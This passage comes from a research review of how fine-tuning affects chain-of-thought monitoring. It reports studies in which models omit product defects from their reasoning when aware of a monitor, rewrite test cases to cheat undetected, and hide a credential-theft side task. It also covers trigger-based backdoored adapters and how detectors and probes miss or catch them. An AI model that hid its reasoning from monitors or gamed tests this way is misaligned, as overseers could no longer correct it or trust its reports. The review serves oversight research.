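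Another model then judged whether each CoT could plausibly have come from a scenario without a defect. It answered no for 93.8% of the behaviour-only CoTs but only 38.4% of the monitor-aware ones. The monitor-aware version often deliberated in general terms about what information to share with the user, without discussing the defect. Theory predicts that this kind of omission is easy for a model, and it requires no code or hidden message.

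Haskins and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use. A better monitor would no doubt catch more, but the judge's figures suggest there is a limit, because most of the monitor-aware CoTs contained nothing that depended on there being a defect. Someone could catch these denials without reading the CoTs, by comparing the answers with the product records.

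The models had more difficulty hiding misbehaviour that took more work. In an agentic task, they had to construct a complete command that would send login credentials to an outsider. When GPT-OSS-120B had information about the monitor, detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where it constructed the command and by 22.5% on its other turns, where it had been mentioning the side task without needing to. The Kimi K2 models showed a similar pattern.

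This supports the necessity argument, because the reasoning the model used to carry out the act mostly stayed visible. But the model became less likely to mention a theft several turns before attempting it, and those early mentions give its operator time to stop it.

### Controllability and later reinforcement learning

Haskins and colleagues found that the more controllable of the eight models hid their reasoning better. They combined each model's compliance with ten CoT instructions into one controllability score and compared this with how far detection of the model's deceptive responses fell in the monitor-aware version. The correlation was 0.80 (p = 0.017), and it rose to 0.90 when they left out the three instructions that only change individual characters, such as letter case.

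With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the increase to 0.90 is too small to mean much. More controllable models may also simply be more capable, and so better at learning from the documents and acting on them.

Neither this study nor METR's tested whether a 22-cent adapter would make a model better at hiding from a monitor. To test this, researchers would have to train one copy of a model to follow CoT instructions, then train both that copy and an unmodified one on the monitoring documents and compare the monitor's recall. Lower recall on the first copy would suggest that controllability helps a model hide its deception, while equal recall would mean the correlation across models probably reflects something else.

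Haskins and colleagues tested what happens when a model that has read about monitoring later undergoes reinforcement learning. They trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model pass by rewriting the test cases. A CoT monitor penalised the model whenever it detected reasoning about rewriting them. Monitor-aware and control models started with similar rates of undetected cheating, but over 150 steps, across five random seeds, the monitor-aware models learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster.

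The controls faced the same monitor pressure, so the documents sped up a process the penalty was already causing. One round of fine-tuning can therefore change the effect of the next. A deployer might merge a stranger's adapter, find nothing wrong with the CoT, and then add its own training with a grader that reads the whole transcript. The adapter would make that grading mistake more harmful, and tests done before the second round could miss this effect.

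### Evasion or a confidentiality rule

Haskins and colleagues describe their monitor-aware models as evading the monitor. A reader who commented on their summary of the study offered a simpler explanation. The documents that taught the models to conceal defects included an "External Advisory Protocol", which told them not to confirm internal information to outsiders. A model that learns someone else reads its CoT may apply the same rule to what it writes there. It would then be keeping company secrets as instructed, not trying to avoid detection or shutdown.

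This explanation fits much of the evidence. It explains why the behaviour-only models, which had learned the rule but not about the monitor, reasoned openly. It also accounts for the general deliberation about what to share, which is what we would expect from a model applying a confidentiality rule. Models deceived more often with a CoT than without one, but this doesn't refute the explanation, since thinking about the rule could also make a model more likely to deny the defect. The authors say it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the model drawing conclusions from the documents and how much comes from a simpler learned habit of avoiding certain concepts.

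Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- Researchers could change what the documents say about the monitor. If they describe it as an internal system with full access to confidential information, a model that is following the rule should discuss defects openly again. A model that is avoiding shutdown should not.
- They could keep an outside reader in the documents but remove the threat of shutdown and any mention of what the monitor looks for. The confidentiality explanation predicts that the defect will still disappear from the CoT, and the evasion explanation predicts a much smaller effect.
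- They could look inside the model for signs that it is still using its knowledge of the defect while leaving it out of the text. The reader also suggested a behavioural version of this test. A model that has stopped drawing on the information altogether should do worse at tasks that need it, and a model that is only hiding it should not.

The internal evidence would show whether the model still uses the knowledge, but not why it leaves it out. A model can follow a confidentiality rule while making full use of the secret. Changing the documents is the better way to find the reason.

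The monitor misses the same denials under either explanation, but the innocent one may be more troubling for an ordinary deployer. Few customers would train a model on threats of shutdown, but many might train one on their internal documents, which could include both a confidentiality policy and a notice that an outside firm reviews the reasoning of the company's AI agents. If a confidentiality rule is enough to cause this effect, the bank could produce it by accident.

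How likely that is depends on how much of the training data is about monitoring. Haskins and colleagues say that their documents gave the models far more concentrated exposure to facts about monitoring than pretraining realistically would, and they present the result as showing that the behaviour can emerge. A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so a few policy documents would make up a larger share of it. But the experiment doesn't show how large that share must be before a model's CoT changes.

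### Compared with removing refusals

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. Lobo and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, list the loss of safety filters among the known side effects of fine-tuning. A model can therefore lose its refusals during training that the customer was already paying for, at no extra cost.

The 22 cents spent on METR's adapter is not comparable to the price of removing refusals, because the adapter raised controllability by about six percentage points and may not have made the monitor any less effective. Haskins and colleagues produced models that a monitor mostly failed to catch, but this took two rounds of training on documents written for the purpose, and the first round taught the models to deceive. On present evidence, removing refusals takes less deliberate effort than hiding reasoning from a monitor.

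In both kinds of damage, a behaviour that looks firmly established may depend on a few words that a little training can change. Van Deventer and colleagues cite earlier work which found that safety training can concentrate its changes in the first few tokens of a response, and they found a similar bottleneck at the start of the CoT.

A deployer would notice lost refusals more easily than a CoT that has stopped mentioning defects. To check for lost refusals, the bank can send its tuned model some harmful requests and read the answers. But a CoT that omits defects reads like one from a model with no defects to mention, so the bank would need cases where it already knew the truth to tell them apart.

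## Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy or shorter reasoning

Most customers who fine-tune a reasoning model want more correct answers, or the same answers for less money, and have no interest in its CoT. Shortening the CoT is an obvious way to save money and waiting time, since Qwen3-8B writes about 4,400 tokens of it for an average problem on a standard maths test. These customers aren't trying to hide the model's reasoning, but the training can still change what the model writes down, or whether it writes any reasoning at all.

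### Three ways to reward a shorter CoT

Korbak and colleagues listed training for shorter CoTs among the ways monitorability could decay. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), using three open reasoning models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained rank-16 adapters by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 competition maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. All the training schemes rewarded correct answers, but each encouraged shorter CoTs in a different way.

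ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at a fixed limit (3,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 4,000 for the other two) and then checks the answer. An attempt that runs over the limit usually loses its answer and so earns no reward. Finishing in 500 tokens instead of 1,000 earns no extra reward.

L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = correctness − α × |target − length|

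Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The target length varies during training, so the customer can choose one later. The team tested L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

The group length penalty, or GLP, compares attempts at the same problem. It adds a weighted length term to the reward for a correct answer:

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Suppose the attempts range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. Before weighting, a correct attempt of 1,000 tokens gains 0.5, one of 2,000 gains nothing, and one of 3,000 loses 0.5. A wrong attempt gains nothing for being short, though it can still lose reward for being long. The incentive to shorten remains however short the attempts become, because the shortest correct one still earns the most.

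ThinkPrune, GLP and the three L1 targets, applied to three models, gave 15 settings.

### Why faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings

The team measured faithfulness as simulatability gain, divided by the largest possible gain. Three other models saw a question, the tuned model's answer and its CoT, and predicted its answer to a similar question. Most of the questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the size of the cut in length was a poor guide to the damage:

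| Model and method | Cut in CoT length | Faithfulness | Consistency | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with a 1,000-token target | About 70% | 38.4% to 21.3% | 91.9% to 84.4% | 92% to 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% to 33.1% | 90.9% to 90.9% | 92% to 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% to 23.0% | 89.1% to 84.9% | 89% to 90% |

The CoTs of Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B shrank by similar proportions, but faithfulness nearly halved in Olmo3-7B and rose slightly in Qwen3-8B. Most of this difference comes from consistency, which the researchers measured by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many matched the model's most common answer. If a model says yes to a question 60% of the time, no observer can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good the CoT is. L1 made Olmo3-7B less consistent, and the lower limit on prediction accuracy accounts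 for about 70% of its loss of faithfulness. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in CoT length (0.46).

On the diabetes questions, Olmo3-7B's faithfulness fell from 76.7% to 11.8% after L1 training. The original model said yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the rest, and its CoTs named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it said yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its CoTs still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the model no longer reliably answered according to glucose level.

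This would matter to a bank that reads a sample of CoTs to learn how its model decides on loans. It matters less to a live monitor, which reads the CoT of the run it is judging and doesn't need to predict another. However, inconsistency doesn't explain the whole loss. When the model gave different answers to the two similar questions, its CoT for one slightly misled observers about the other even before training. In 10 of the 15 settings, training made this worse by 3 to 8 percentage points.

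A customer who ran ordinary tests would have rejected the Olmo3-7B adapter, which lost 21 points of maths accuracy. Training with L1 also gave that model little control over its CoT length. With targets of 512 and 3,000 tokens, its CoTs on the maths test averaged 1,231 and 1,422 tokens. The Qwen3-4B adapter, however, kept its maths accuracy and lost only two points on general knowledge, so a customer might well have deployed it even though its faithfulness fell by nearly ten points.

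### What the monitor still caught

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability separately, with two intervention evaluations and OpenAI's g-mean² score. One evaluation tested sycophancy by revealing the user's opinions, either in a short profile or in material such as emails. The other added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong option. The monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read only the CoT.

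On sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some had CoTs that were 70% shorter. Even the shortest CoTs began by summarising the user's profile and then related the answer to the user's views. On the medical questions, most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered each model's score by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

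The heavily compressed models' CoTs obscured the misleading sentence's influence in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the CoT had ignored the sentence in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. When Qwen3-4B gave the suggested answer, the share of responses that mentioned the sentence but presented it as confirmation of a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor was instructed not to flag a suggestion that the model had used only to check a finished answer. A broader rule might catch some of these cases, but with more false alarms.

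The 512-token target also cut maths accuracy by at least 20 points on all three models, so the largest losses of monitorability came in adapters that a customer would probably have rejected anyway. This result is more reassuring for deployers than the drop in faithfulness, but it covers only a narrow kind of monitoring. The team did not test agents, because even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough in early trials.

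The scores also leave out changes in how easily a model is misled. On Olmo3-7B, GLP raised the effect of one misleading sentence, measured as the increase in the probability of the wrong answer the sentence suggested, from 0.25 to 0.39. A monitor that caught the same share of influenced answers would then miss over 50% more of them. The sycophancy comparison doesn't have this problem, since the effect of the users' opinions hardly changed.

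### A compressed model with a lower judged score

In the study that reproduced the monitor-aware GPT-OSS-120B, Anwar and colleagues also shortened that model's CoTs. They used Tinker to train a rank-32 adapter on graduate-level science questions, with eight attempts at each question. They penalized length only when all eight attempts were correct. Attempts up to the median length received no penalty, and above the median the penalty rose to a full point for the longest attempt.

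After 200 steps, the median CoT on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. The team rated the CoTs for legibility and coverage using the prompt from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, and used the geometric mean of the two ratings as the monitorability score.

| Test | Judged monitorability, out of 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 to 3.480 | 50.4% to 44.3% |
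| AIME (competition maths) | 3.869 to 3.628 | 77.9% to 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 to 3.872 | 78.6% to 75.5% |

More than half of the fall on GPQA-Diamond came in the first 100 steps. Training for 200 steps used only 3,200 attempts. If these averaged 1,000 tokens, training on them would cost about $2.40 at Thinking Machines Lab's price, excluding the cost of generating them.

Testing a model trained to reason more briefly only on the kind of question used in training can miss larger accuracy losses on other kinds. Science accuracy fell by six points, but maths accuracy fell by 19. The penalty had applied only to questions that the model could answer every time, yet the model apparently also shortened its reasoning on problems that needed more.

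The two teams measured different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that monitorability mostly survives. The amount of compression doesn't explain the different results, since both teams cut CoTs by about two thirds in some settings. The compression experiment on GPT-OSS-120B didn't test whether a monitor could detect anything. Its coverage score drops when a CoT skips steps, even if the CoT openly names the user's opinion as the reason for an answer. In one published example, the compressed model notes that a quantum number can change by −1, 0 or 1, then continues with only the 0 case. Fully explaining a physics problem takes many such steps, far more than the one sentence needed to admit to a user's influence.

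Bürger and colleagues distinguish monitoring of influence, which concerns why a model gave an answer, from monitoring of process, which concerns the steps it took. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested influence, while coverage is closer to process. Under this distinction, the two sets of results are compatible, because a compressed CoT can lose many of its working steps and still mention what swayed the answer, at least until compression becomes severe. A position paper, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), likewise argues that researchers should state which property each claim about oversight concerns.

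Another measurement by Anwar and colleagues supports this. They looked for passages in the CoT that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer. Before compression, 41.9% of GPQA-Diamond CoTs contained at least one such passage, and afterwards 37.4% did, a difference well within the margin of error. The average CoT shrank from 71 sentences to 24, so much of the deleted text seems to have had little effect on the answer.

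Which result matters to the bank depends on what its monitor looks for. A monitor that checks whether a customer's opinion swayed some advice may lose little from compression, but one that follows an agent through a long repair of payment software needs the steps to appear in the written reasoning. Neither team tested whether a compressed agent still mentions cheating. The simplest test would be to compress one model, apply both measures, and give it coding tasks where the tester can count the cheats independently.

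Training the model to compress its CoT also raised its compliance with instructions about the CoT from 3.2% to 9.1%, although the training contained no such instructions. Accuracy tests can't detect this change. A shorter CoT has fewer chances to break a rule, and after correcting for length the figure was 6.1%. The correction is approximate because it uses an average relationship taken from other models. Still, this looks like a case of unrelated training raising controllability, which METR had thought plausible.

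### Rewards for correct answers

Customers who want accuracy can use reinforcement learning without any length penalty. Researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in such training even though nothing rewards it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps on different kinds of problem with checkable answers. Their score multiplies a monitor's sensitivity by its specificity, mostly on questions with added hints. This table shows the gains averaged over both models:

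| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the score of the best checkpoint in its period, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true value. The comparison between kinds of training data is more informative. Gains from training on mathematics or science alone soon stopped, while gains from the full mixture continued. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code and in tests of deliberate underperformance.

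Instruction-following data helped most, even when the team added it late. Models trained on the other three kinds of data peaked at 0.542 for Qwen3-4B and 0.420 for the smaller model. Models trained for 600 steps on those data and then 600 on instructions reached 0.639 and 0.566, respectively. They also trained for 400 more steps, although late training on other data usually added little. Unlike METR's examples, these instructions did not deal with the CoT itself. Xiong and colleagues did not test controllability, so their result doesn't show whether this training also makes a CoT easier to manipulate.

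More capable models were not reliably more monitorable. Instruction training made the smaller model much more monitorable but considerably worse at other tasks, which most customers would not accept. The smaller model scored higher when trained on easier maths problems. Its average score was 0.39 with problems it could solve at least half the time and 0.21 with problems it could solve at most half the time. The lower score may be because the model found too few correct answers to learn a stable way of reasoning.

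In another comparison, training with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt gave a monitorability score of 0.29, while a limit of 4,096 gave 0.36 (higher is better). So a tighter length limit during training doesn't have to reduce monitorability. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that a model is easier to monitor when it thinks for longer, because OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of finished models, not the length limit during training.

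The explanation for the gains gives some reason for caution. As monitorability rose, the models' responses became less varied, the reasoning and the answer both attended more to the prompt, and the answer attended less to the reasoning. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that draws heavily on the prompt may mention them more often without relying more on its CoT, a risk the researchers call a "false sense of monitorability". To test for this, they changed the conclusion of a CoT and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the main score on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

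These gains may also depend on the model having few opportunities to cheat. In the earlier experiments with loopholes, rewarding only task performance lowered a monitor's accuracy.

### Training on answers alone

A simpler risk of supervised fine-tuning is that the CoT disappears. A company's training data usually pairs questions with answers, without CoTs. The training software therefore inserts an empty reasoning block or omits the block, and the model learns to leave out its reasoning as well as to imitate the answers.

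*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured how often four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still wrote a complete, non-empty CoT after LoRA fine-tuning on chemistry questions. The training data used either the model's default format or one with empty reasoning blocks. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the rate on chemistry questions fell to 0% with both formats, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Llama-R1-8B's rate also fell to 0% with the default format, but was 71% with empty blocks. Olmo3-7B's rate ended at about 60%, and most of its failures were CoTs that it began but didn't finish.

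The damage spread to other subjects. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid CoT only 60% of the time under its default format, and its accuracy dropped to 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it did write one, so it was reasoning in writing less often but no less well. Code was generally less affected. The default format preserved fewer CoTs than the alternative for three of the four models on at least one test, so it was not a safe choice.

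Empty CoTs differ from the effect that Lobo and colleagues measured in 2024, when fine-tuned chat models still wrote out steps but seemed to depend on them less. They warned that their faithfulness metrics were at an early stage, but a program can count empty CoTs without such metrics. The chemistry answers did include explanations, so a reader would still see some reasoning, but that reasoning is part of the answer, which training shapes to look right. A monitoring system could easily miss the change if it treated an empty CoT as unsuspicious.

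Loss masking prevents much of the damage with almost no drawbacks. The trainer leaves an empty reasoning block in the data but excludes it from the training objective, so the model isn't trained to copy it. Twist and colleagues found that masking preserved far more CoTs on chemistry questions for Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, and kept CoT rates high on mathematics and code for the first two. For Llama-R1-8B, between 54% and 62% of chemistry responses still had a valid CoT after fine-tuning. They measured only whether a CoT was present, not whether it was faithful or useful to a monitor.

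Customers may have little incentive to take this precaution. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. An adapter trained on the decision alone had a macro-F1 (the average of F1 over the two choices) of 0.620 with thinking off and 0.367 with thinking on. The original model scored 0.536 with thinking on. A customer who wanted the best product would therefore turn thinking off, leaving no CoT to monitor. Masked training preserved the CoT in about 99% of cases but did not improve decisions, because it used only examples that the model already got right.

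Ashkboos and colleagues found similar incentives in their work on financial headlines. Training on labels alone gave better results than including a larger model's reasoning, and it was faster because each example was much shorter. Summarising the larger model's reasoning only partly closed the gap in calibration.

### Training on another model's reasoning

Adding CoTs from another model to the fine-tuning data usually keeps the fine-tuned model reasoning in writing. When Twist and colleagues added CoTs from GPT-5-mini to their chemistry data, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid CoT nearly every time on all three subjects. But Olmo3-7B, trained on the same data, wrote valid CoTs on only 24% of chemistry questions and 22% of mathematics questions, lower rates than with either form of masking.

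Fine-tuning can make the content of a CoT worse even if the model still writes one. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 medical CoTs from a DeepSeek model. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. A judge model checked each step for factual errors, and the share of faulty steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the DeepSeek model. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found that the share of faulty steps rose by about 13 percentage points.

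Choosing only runs with correct answers doesn't solve the problem. On questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% before training to 37.5% after. A correct answer letter is little evidence that the claims in a medical explanation are true, so the student model can learn to choose better options and write like an expert without learning the facts. The effect was smaller in 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. It was absent on a set of school science questions with short explanations, and it reversed for Mistral-7B, a weaker model that needed the medical knowledge.

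The drop in factual quality hurts a doctor who relies on the CoT as medical evidence, but it doesn't necessarily make the CoT less monitorable, because a false statement about kidney function can still be part of how the model reached its answer. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that the student had begun to choose answers first and justify them later. The probability of its answer before it wrote anything was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original model, and it settled on an answer later in the CoT. The student may therefore depend on its CoT more than the original model did, which should help a monitor looking for the reason behind an answer.

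High accuracy is also weak evidence that a model has learned sound reasoning from its examples. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Models given swapped traces lost their accuracy only on large problems, which fits the argument that a model needs its written reasoning for long computations but not short ones.

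### Which ordinary choices are risky

Training on answers alone without masking is the clearest risk, because the model can stop writing CoTs while its accuracy improves. It is also the easiest to catch, since the bank can run a few hundred prompts with its deployment settings and count the missing, empty and unfinished CoTs.

Very short length targets are also risky, but in the experiments so far they reduced accuracy enough for a broad test to detect. Milder pressure needs more care because it can make a model less faithful while leaving it accurate, as GLP did with Qwen3-4B. The same recipe made Qwen3-8B more faithful, so a good result on one model doesn't show that the method is safe for another. Borrowed CoTs are a poor choice when people will rely on the individual statements, unless someone checks the steps as well as the answers.

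A moderate generation limit looks safer. ThinkPrune shortened CoTs by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing faithfulness, though faithfulness fell by 3.6 points on Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning on a varied set of problems that the model can often solve also looks fairly safe if the scoring has no loophole. Loopholes are easier to avoid for maths questions than for the refund agent, whose tests checked a single order.

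## Tests of whether the damage can be detected and repaired

The bank can choose a less damaging way to train its own model, but a deployer that installs a stranger's adapter can only examine the finished weights. Damage from careless training is easier to detect. If the adapter removes some or all of the reasoning from the CoT on every prompt, a comparison with the original model will show the change. A malicious adapter may behave normally until the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Researchers have built adapters whose visible reasoning and answer diverge only when a trigger is present. A deployer that doesn't know the trigger could run all the usual monitorability tests on such an adapter and find nothing wrong.

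### Scanning a stranger's adapter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested two ways of finding backdoored adapters. The adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a classifier that labels prompts as attacks or as harmless. The backdoored ones labeled an attack as harmless when the prompt contained the trigger. On ordinary prompts they were right about 95% of the time, much like clean adapters, so an accuracy test would not have detected them.

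The behavioural test adds each of 21 phrases to the start of known attacks and records how often the adapter labels them harmless. A clean adapter's rate is close to zero for every phrase. The test flags an adapter if its average rate is high, or if the rate for one phrase is far above the average. Lelle tried it on 30 doctored adapters and four clean ones. Both statistics separated the groups perfectly as long as some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, the test caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic. The adapters it missed had triggers that worked only some of the time. With another kind of trigger, looking for a single outlying phrase failed completely unless some of the phrases resembled that trigger.

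The test was guaranteed to raise no false alarms on the four clean adapters because Lelle set the threshold at their highest score. If other clean adapters resemble those four, about one in five would score above the threshold.

A weight scan examines an adapter's weights without running the model. Lelle measured how much each adapter changed each of the model's matrices and how unevenly the changes were distributed. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scan separated doctored from clean adapters perfectly (AUROC 1.00). On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random starting values of the training run affected the weights more than the doctored examples did. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other adapters for the smaller model, it missed every doctored one at rank 8 and flagged every clean one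 at rank 32. The behavioural test's threshold worked without adjustment on the larger Qwen model and a small Llama model.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, examined the weights of 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in more detail. The product BA that an adapter adds to each matrix can be split into a few independent patterns, each with its own strength. Paul recorded the strengths, how evenly they were spread, and how closely the main patterns matched those of an average healthy adapter.

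A simple classifier correctly sorted all 11 test adapters into healthy and damaged. However, all the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and none of the damaged ones did, so the classifier may only have detected the training method. A comparison between adapters trained by the same method is more convincing. Paul used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to make some adapters favour harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. The classifier also separated these two groups without error, but on only five test adapters.

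Paul then applied a classifier trained to detect damage from preference training to adapters made by writing a chosen direction directly into the weights. Its AUROC was 0.00 because it rated every one of these adapters as healthier than every preference-trained one, even though they were so badly damaged that they could no longer produce coherent text. Anyone who ran them would have noticed the damage, but the classifier alone would have passed them.

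Neither study involved a CoT. To adapt the behavioural test, a tester could put different phrases in front of tasks where they can count cheating independently, then compare the monitor's recall for each phrase. This would take a lot of compute, since testing 21 phrases with 200 misbehaving runs each requires 4,200 such runs. A weight scan would take little compute, but someone would first have to collect adapters known to damage CoTs, covering each training method a deployer is likely to meet. Li and colleagues found a similar lack of generality in wider tests of fine-tuning security, where a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

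### Reading the model's internal states

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. If the probe was trained on labelled examples of cheating, a high total means the current activations resemble those examples. Using the probe takes very little computation compared with running the model.

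*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested linear probes on open models that had learned to hide their cheating under monitor pressure. It used one coding environment with honest solutions and another where only cheating earned the task reward. Probes that read activations from the CoT still had high recall after the models had fooled the text monitor. This suggests that information about the cheating was still inside the model, though high recall alone doesn't make the probes ready for deployment.

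Probes may add little when the CoT is still informative. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested them on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model searching for security flaws in code. The probes detected whether key reasoning steps were present, with average AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but text-only classifiers did about as well. The case for probes is therefore strongest when the CoT has lost information.

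A deployer could also run the probe on the monitor's activations. *A False Average* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B as a monitor of coding agents whose hacks came with innocent-looking reasoning. The monitor's own verdicts separated these hacks from legitimate solutions with an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.94. When the monitor saw only the agents' actions, the probe reached 0.78, so the rest of its advantage came from the reasoning text. The monitor may recognise the hack internally but fail to flag it because of the innocent explanation, though the paper's control experiment couldn't confirm this. The method would still suit deployers of fine-tuned models, because an adapter changes the monitored model's weights but not the monitor's.

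### Whether probes need retraining

The bank, the host and the installer all hold the tuned weights, so any of them could run a probe on the tuned model, but a customer who sees only the model's text could not. It is harder to know whether a probe trained on the original model still works after tuning.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to recognise four properties of a prompt, such as whether it was harmful or contained personal information. After the models were fine-tuned with rank-16 adapters, the AUROC of the unchanged probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. In 13.75% of cases it fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Merging the adapter into the model's weights made almost no difference.

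Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Duan retrained the probe on the tuned model's activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An easier repair needs no labels. The deployer runs the same prompts through the original and tuned models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it by Duan's fairly lenient standard, which counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

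A probe can also fail in practice with little change in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which the probe raises a flag. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying model. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

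Resetting the probe's threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase. The deployer has to protect those prompts, because contaminating 1% of them could reduce the share of harmful prompts the probe catches to below 2%. Shire and Kim also found that someone who controls the update can sometimes evade checks that use no labels, although a later check with labelled harmful prompts caught each such case.

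Most of this evidence comes from probes applied to prompts, while a probe for cheating would have to be applied to what the model writes. In a small comparison by Duan, probes on responses lost 0.082 of AUROC after fine-tuning and probes on prompts lost 0.030. Labels for cheating are also harder to reuse than labels for harmful prompts. A harmful prompt is still harmful after fine-tuning, but the tuned model produces new CoTs and actions, so someone has to label its runs for cheating again. A deployer that can label these runs can also measure its text monitor directly.

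A probe needs even more attention if the deployer trains the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. It tests probes that are updated or refitted as the model changes.

### Rewarding a CoT that predicts the output

A deployer that finds an adapter has damaged the CoT can discard the adapter or try to repair the model with more training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar et al.) tested a repair that rewards CoTs for being informative about the output. This training uses no labels and no monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to evade.

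For each prompt x, the model writes n CoTs, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output, o₁ to oₙ. The reward for the i-th pair is

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and π is the probability that the model assigns to that output after the given prompt and CoT. The sum runs over all n CoTs. In words, a CoT earns more if its output is more likely after that CoT than after a typical CoT for the same prompt.

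Suppose the refund agent writes four CoTs. Its special-case edit has a probability of 0.8 after the CoT in which the agent announces it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before division by length is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four CoTs were bland and the edit had a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward would be zero.

The full objective is

maximise R(θ) subject to D(π_θ ‖ π₀) ≤ ε

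where θ stands for the weights being trained. R(θ) summarises the rewards with most emphasis on the least informative CoTs. In practice, rewards above the 75th percentile for a prompt are capped, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest CoTs clearer still. D, a chi-squared divergence, measures how far the outputs that follow a given CoT have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and ε limits this movement. The limit discourages private codes, since giving an old phrase a new meaning would change which output follows it.

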